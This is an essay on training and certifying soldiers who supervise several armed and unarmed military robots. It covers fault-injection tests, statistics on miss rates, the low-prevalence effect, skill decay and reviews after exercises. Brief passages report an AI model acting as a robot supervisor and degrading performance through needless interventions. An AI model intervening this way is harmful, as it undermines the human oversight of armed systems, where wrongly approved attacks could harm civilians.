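Simulators suit the middle of the course. An instructor can make a robot cross the stream twenty times, show the same truck with and without a bystander, and cut all eight links without losing any equipment. But a simulator can reproduce only the failures its programmers know about. It may leave out wet leaves on a camera or a hill that blocks the radio, and trainees could come to believe that robots fail only in the ways the simulator shows.

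The patrol's trainees should therefore use one real robot in the first stage and all eight in the last. A day in the field after the stages on faults and lost links would also be worthwhile. Whenever a real robot does something unexpected, the instructors can add that behavior to the simulator for the next class.

### Specialists or every soldier

Supporters of using specialists argue that supervising robots is too big a job to add to another one. Chief Warrant Officer Jerry Brown of 1st Special Forces Command said that robotics "cannot be an additional task or an additional hat" for a member of a special forces team. Specialists can also stay in the job long enough to approach the hours that Hawley and colleagues recommend.

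But a robotics technician at brigade headquarters can't answer G3's request at 05:57. Whoever answers it must also know the order, the ground and the rules of engagement, and an infantry sergeant already knows much of this. Bell similarly concluded from his exercise that training should concentrate on the fundamentals of fighting. Specialists are also hard to replace when they are killed or ill.

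It seems best to give soldiers different amounts of training. The patrol needs two soldiers who have completed the course, and preferably a third in reserve. Everyone else needs perhaps half a day to learn the stop word, how to stay safe around the robots, and what the robots do when they lose their link. The technicians can keep the list of known failures up to date and build the scenarios.

### Whether to teach piloting first

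Hawley and colleagues leave open whether trainees should learn piloting first. In favour of it, they point out that an automated system may give beginners no easy tasks to build their skills on, and that software which filters information can keep them from learning to recognise signs of trouble. For example, a trainee who sees only the label "military truck" never has to work out what makes a truck military. Supervisors may also have to take over manually, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people had trouble returning to manual control after working with the most automated of the aids they tested.

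But manual skill doesn't make people check a machine. The students in both Berlin experiments had practised finding faults by hand for hours before they used the assistant, and in the smaller experiment 74% still followed its wrong diagnosis. Steering through obstacle courses also leaves less time to practise watching several robots.

About half of the first stage, or ten hours, should be enough for driving by hand. Trainees should use those hours to learn how the ground looks through G2's camera, how far G2 travels before it stops, and how to rescue it. Speed through an obstacle course hardly matters for this job. If trainees later take too long to rescue a robot while the other seven wait, the unit can add driving hours.

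## Testing whether a soldier is ready to supervise

Trainees who finish the course still need a test, and under US rules each service decides what counts as a pass. If a soldier supervises eight robots on a test mission, the mission's success doesn't prove that the soldier supervised well, because good robots may succeed without any help.

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, sent three or four ground robots through a course to find 16 hidden objects in half an hour. An expert operator could direct the robots in six missions, but in six others only launched them and confirmed what they had detected. The directed robots found 90 of 96 objects and the undirected robots found 81. Most of the gap came from one pair of missions, in which the undirected robots got stuck at a narrow gap and found 7 objects, while the directed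 robots found 14. In another pair, both teams found all 16, and the undirected robots finished four minutes sooner.

A soldier who gave no directions would therefore have passed on one course and failed on another. A mission can also score well despite an operator's neglect. In one mission, 15 of the 16 objects were found, but the operator didn't look at the image of a dummy survivor until ten minutes after a robot detected it. Nobody had asked the operators to review images quickly, but on a patrol such a delay could matter more than the score.

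Supervisors can also make robots perform worse. In the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, robots helped by novices didn't cover significantly more ground than the robot working alone. In one of the four scenarios, the robot did better without help, and few people noticed its one real mistake, going back down a tunnel it had already explored. Novices were about as confident as experts (7.0 versus 6.8 out of 10), so asking soldiers whether they feel ready can't replace testing them.

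*Body and Soul* (2026) describes a similar problem with an AI model as the supervisor. Under supervision, the robot failed 11 tasks that it had completed alone, and the model had intervened in all 11. In one case, the model told the robot to fetch a spatula that it was already using to stir corn.

### A test for the patrol

Examiners learn more if they inject faults and record what the soldier does about each one. The patrol's test could use five kinds of fault, six times each:

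| Fault | Does an alert sound? | Right response | Too late when |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2 heads for the stream | Yes | Halt it or correct its route | It can no longer stop before the 15-metre line |
| G2 reports a position 30 metres too far from the stream | No | Compare it with D1's picture and halt G2 | Same |
| D1 films the wrong crossroads | No | Send it to the right one | Two minutes have passed |
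| D2 and G3 label a hay lorry as a military truck, and G3 asks to fire | No | Refuse | The soldier approves |
| G4 comes back from a lost link and follows an old order | No | Halt it and resend the order | Two minutes have passed |

The test has 60 ordinary events between the faults: 24 false alerts, 12 small delays that the order allows and 24 valid requests to fire. Without these events, a soldier could get full marks by halting every robot and refusing every shot.

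The main test takes ten hours over two days, with eight robots and unloaded guns. Half of the faults come in quiet periods, when the robots send about one request a minute, and half in busy periods, when they send two and a half. Each request takes 20 seconds, so the soldier is busy 33% of the time in quiet periods and 83% in busy ones, which exceeds the 70% limit. Examiners should mix quiet and busy periods through both days so that they don't mistake tiredness for overload.

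The examiner first spends an hour injecting faults, announcing beforehand which kind to look for. The main test, some weeks later, is a ten-hour watch in what appears to be an ordinary exercise, with two unannounced faults. A soldier who catches wrong positions only when told to look for them can recognise the fault but isn't looking for it during the watch. A soldier who misses them both times needs more instruction.

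### Scoring the test

A soldier who notices a fault too late to act on it should be scored as having missed it. *PREFAIL* (2026), a study of software that predicts failures in robots lifting and placing objects, scores warnings the same way. A soldier who notices G2 only 15 seconds before it reaches the line gets no credit, because stopping it takes 22 seconds.

However, *PREFAIL* scores a correct warning highest when it comes at the last useful moment, because the robot then gets the most work done. An army shouldn't copy that scoring rule, because a supervisor with seven other robots needs time to spare.

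Examiners also shouldn't insist on one sequence of actions. Hawley and colleagues note that in complex jobs, several routes can lead to essentially the same result, so standards based on the time and errors of each step don't work well. The soldier might halt G2 at once or look through D1's camera first, and either is fine if G2 stays away from the water. But the soldier should say aloud what seems to be wrong, since someone can correctly halt G2 while misunderstanding the problem.

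Here are invented results for two soldiers whose patrols both reached their posts on time and kept watch:

| Measure | Soldier A | Soldier B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults handled in time, quiet periods | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Faults handled in time, busy periods | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Median time to notice a fault | 16 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Needless interventions | 5 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Wrong targets approved | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
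| Sound requests refused | 3 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Soldier B looks faster only because the median leaves out the faults that B never noticed. B also interferes less and approves every sound request, so a combined mark could make the two soldiers look about equal. The examiner should keep the lines separate, because no number of correct approvals makes up for two attacks on farm vehicles. B may be ready for four robots, and a certificate should state how many robots it covers.

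Noticing a problem and fixing it also need separate scores. In an audit of another AI supervisor, *Body and Soul* reports that only 11 of 35 failed attempts recovered after the supervisor stepped in.

### Frequent faults make soldiers look more attentive

The earlier example assumed that real patrols have one departure from orders without an alert every ten hours. The main test has three faults an hour, 30 times that rate, and people who find faults often are more willing to believe they have found another.

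*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People searched images for targets such as weapons in luggage or signs of disease. The targets were either common, appearing in about half of the images, or rare. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that no target was there, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't change significantly.

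A higher threshold for questioning reports is enough to make a soldier miss many wrong ones. Suppose that when half of all reports are wrong, a soldier questions 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the good ones. Wrong reports then become rare, and the soldier starts to need stronger signs of error before questioning a report. If the threshold rises by 0.8 standard deviations on the scale of how suspicious reports look, the soldier questions only 2% of good reports but also only 68% of wrong ones. Misses rise from 10% to 32%, although the soldier is as skilled as before. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments with increases of about this size.

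Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern. Earlier studies cited in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* found it in drivers too. Driving is closer to a supervisor's job because the scene moves and time is short.

The average shift is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects. The shift was also larger when people were told after every image whether they had been right, and some studies found no shift without that feedback. Soldiers on patrol seldom get such feedback. There is good evidence that rare faults are easier to miss, but it isn't enough to calculate how many a supervisor would miss in the field.

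Examiners can't recreate field conditions by telling soldiers that faults will be rare. Expectations formed through experience affect a search differently from expectations based on instructions, according to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*. Soldiers have to experience the long quiet periods themselves, which is why the watch lasts ten hours.

Injected faults can also change what a soldier looks for. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T that appeared in one display out of ten. They found it more often when the researchers mixed in extra displays that contained a T and gave feedback on those. In a second experiment with two possible targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often the extra displays had shown it. A test with many wrong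 positions may therefore help a soldier notice wrong positions but do little to help them notice frozen pictures.

Airports already use this method on the job. Their Threat Image Projection system puts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they catch one. Screeners who fall below a monthly standard must take remedial training. An army could do something similar with unarmed robots on routine watches. It would be reckless on an armed patrol near an enemy, because a fake fault could distract the sergeant from a real one.

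### How many faults are enough

Suppose a soldier misses a share p of faults. The chance of missing none of n independent faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Faults, none missed | True miss rate could still be | Hours at three faults an hour | Hours at one fault every ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
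| 6 | 39% | 2 | 60 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10 | 300 |
| 99 | 3% | 33 | 990 |
| 299 | 1% | 100 | 2,990 |

A soldier with a perfect score on the patrol's test might still miss almost one fault in ten overall, and up to 39% of any single kind of fault, because the test has six examples of each. One miss in 30 raises the overall limit to 15%, and Soldier A, who missed three, could have a true miss rate as high as 24%. To allow one miss and still show a miss rate below 3%, examiners need 157 faults.

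The faults also have to be independent. If the examiner shifts G2's position at the same bend 30 times, the soldier learns to check that bend, and the 30 faults provide little more evidence than one would.

A longer test with no misses allowed would exclude weak soldiers, but also many good ones. These are the chances of passing:

| True miss rate | None missed in 30 | At most one missed in 30 | None missed in 99 |
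|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 96% | 37% |
| 3% | 40% | 77% | 5% |
| 10% | 4% | 18% | Almost 0% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 1% | Almost 0% |

Allowing one missed fault in 30 seems the most sensible rule for an individual, as long as the miss isn't approving an attack on a wrong target. The rule rejects nearly everyone who misses a fifth of faults and accepts most people who miss very few. It can't show that a particular soldier misses fewer than 3%, which is one more reason for graduates to start with unarmed robots.

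### Pooling results across a unit

If twelve soldiers each face 25 faults and miss none of the 300, their average miss rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. No practical test of a single soldier could show a rate that low.

The average can hide a weak soldier, though. If eleven soldiers never miss a fault and the twelfth misses one in ten, the average miss rate is 0.8%. The twelfth still has a 7% chance of catching 25 faults in a row. A unit should therefore use pooled results to judge its course, screens and number of robots per soldier, but never to certify an individual.

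Pooling makes sense only if the soldiers had the same training, robots, software and workload, and if nobody had heard about the faults from a colleague. The pool must include everyone who took the test, because leaving out those who failed would make the course look better than it is. Each kind of fault needs its own pool, because skill at catching one kind may not carry over to another, as in the Berlin experiments. Twelve soldiers who are each tested on six faults of one kind produce 72 results. If they miss none, that is enough to show a miss rate below about 4% for that kind.

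Pooling results across soldiers is most useful for long watches. If the same twelve soldiers each do one long watch every two months, with two faults per watch, the unit collects 144 results in a year. Catching every fault would put their average miss rate for fairly rare faults below 2.1%. The calculation is no longer valid if new people arrive or the robots change during the year.

### What existing qualifications test

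The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Aircrew Evaluation Criteria* (2023) sets out how examiners test the pilot and sensor operator of the MQ-9, a large armed drone. A fully qualified pilot normally stays within 150 feet of the intended altitude, and one who strays by more than 200 feet fails that item. Examiners grade situational awareness, safety and discipline in every evaluation. Mission checks must also cover rules of engagement and the loss of GPS. Lost communications and a lost data link are listed but not marked as required.

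This is a serious test of a crew flying one aircraft, but it doesn't measure how a person divides attention among several, or how long they take to notice a departure that sets off no alert. The emergency part of a basic qualification can also cover as few as eight procedures. Even if these were a fair sample of possible emergencies, eight correct answers would be consistent with an error rate of 31%.

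Fort Stewart's drone school has a narrower test still, with individual qualification that Military Times reports concentrates on basic manoeuvres. Chief Warrant Officer Jonathan Morrison, who helped to set up the training, wants more: "You can be qualified, but can you be well qualified?"

Hawley and colleagues complained in 2006 that the Army had pages of detailed standards for separate air defence tasks, and that a trainee could meet each one and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle. They wanted standards for the whole job, or for meaningful parts of it. The Defense Science Board also asked for Patriot exercises with "unbriefed surprises". Both recommendations suit supervisors of several robots at least as well as Patriot crews.

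### When skills fade or software changes

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), an analysis of 457 reports, estimates that people who don't use a skill lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. Suppose training raised the share of faults a soldier catches from 50% to 90%. If the loss is steady, the soldier would catch 81% after three months without practice and 70% after six and a half, but would still answer requests almost as quickly as before.

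These figures come from procedural skills that involve movement, so they are only a rough guide to supervising robots. A soldier's ability to notice a wrong label could fade faster or more slowly.

The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Aircrew Training* (2023) requires inexperienced crew members to fly a mission at least every 30 days and practise releasing weapons at least every 45. For experienced members, the limits are 45 and 60 days. Those who miss a deadline must make up the missed item, usually under an instructor, and they lose their qualification after a lapse of 180 days.

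Similar deadlines would suit the patrol, but flying hours are the wrong measure for a supervisor, because a sergeant could do ten quiet watches without meeting a wrong position. A better rule would require supervisors to handle a few injected faults of every kind each month and repeat the full test every six months.

An update to the robots' software can make a soldier's knowledge out of date overnight. Suppose G4 used to stop after 30 seconds without contact, and now stops after 60. A sergeant who remembers the old rule will search a circle with a radius of 30 metres when G4 could be 60 metres away. Before soldiers use an update, the unit should run its stored scenarios on the new software and see what the robots do differently, because the manufacturer's list of changes may be incomplete. How much retesting follows depends on the result:

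| What changed | What soldiers do before the next patrol |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the robots' behaviour or the screen | Read a short note |
| Routes, stopping or lost-link behaviour | Predict what the robots will do in ten new situations, then handle faults involving the change |
| The screen or the ranking of alerts | Repeat the busy periods of the test |
| Target recognition or firing modes | Repeat all the attack decisions; the guns stay locked until they pass |

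The Air Force requires simulators used for checks to have the same software as the unit's aircraft and control station. Armies should adopt that rule for ground robots and retest soldiers after the software improves. If a new version mislabels half as many trucks, soldiers may become less likely to question the remaining errors.

### Finding the cause in the recordings

When a robot crosses the stream in an exercise, the order, the screen or the amount of work may be at fault rather than the supervisor. To find out, reviewers need the robots' logs and recordings of the screen and the soldier's voice. Robinson and colleagues collected all of these, and had someone who hadn't operated the robots review the recordings of the undirected missions to check that the scoring was fair.

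Reviewers should first work out what the soldier could have known and when. Suppose the alert about G2 came at 05:54:00, and the sergeant had to start acting on it by 05:54:43. The recording shows that the sergeant worked on D3's battery until 05:54:25, then watched D1's video with 18 seconds left to start on G2. If G2 was at the top of the alert list, this was the sergeant's mistake, but if the station had put the battery first, the display was partly at fault.

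Other cases have different causes. If the order only forbade G2 from crossing the stream "on the way" to its post, and G2 waded in after arriving, the cause was a bad order.

A frozen picture from D1 can show that the task is impossible. The order allows gaps in the watch of up to 30 seconds, but the sergeant checks each robot only about once a minute. Even with perfectly regular checks, the sergeant would notice half of all frozen pictures too late. More training won't change that, so the station itself has to check how old the picture is.

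When the cause is unclear, reviewers can replay the same minutes to other qualified soldiers and change one thing at a time:

| Change in the replay | Likely cause if most colleagues now catch the fault |
|---|---|
| None | The supervisor's error |
| Fewer requests from other robots | Too much work |
| The missing information made prominent | The display |
| The commander's purpose stated clearly | The order |

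Each colleague should see only one version, because the first one they see gives away the answer. They also shouldn't know how the exercise ended, because the warning looks obvious once people know that G2 went into the water. Hawley objected to this kind of hindsight in the Patriot case.

If the order, the display or the workload caused a miss, the examiner should remove it from the soldier's score and test the soldier on another fault. The miss should stay in the unit's pooled results, because on a real patrol the robot would still have crossed the stream.
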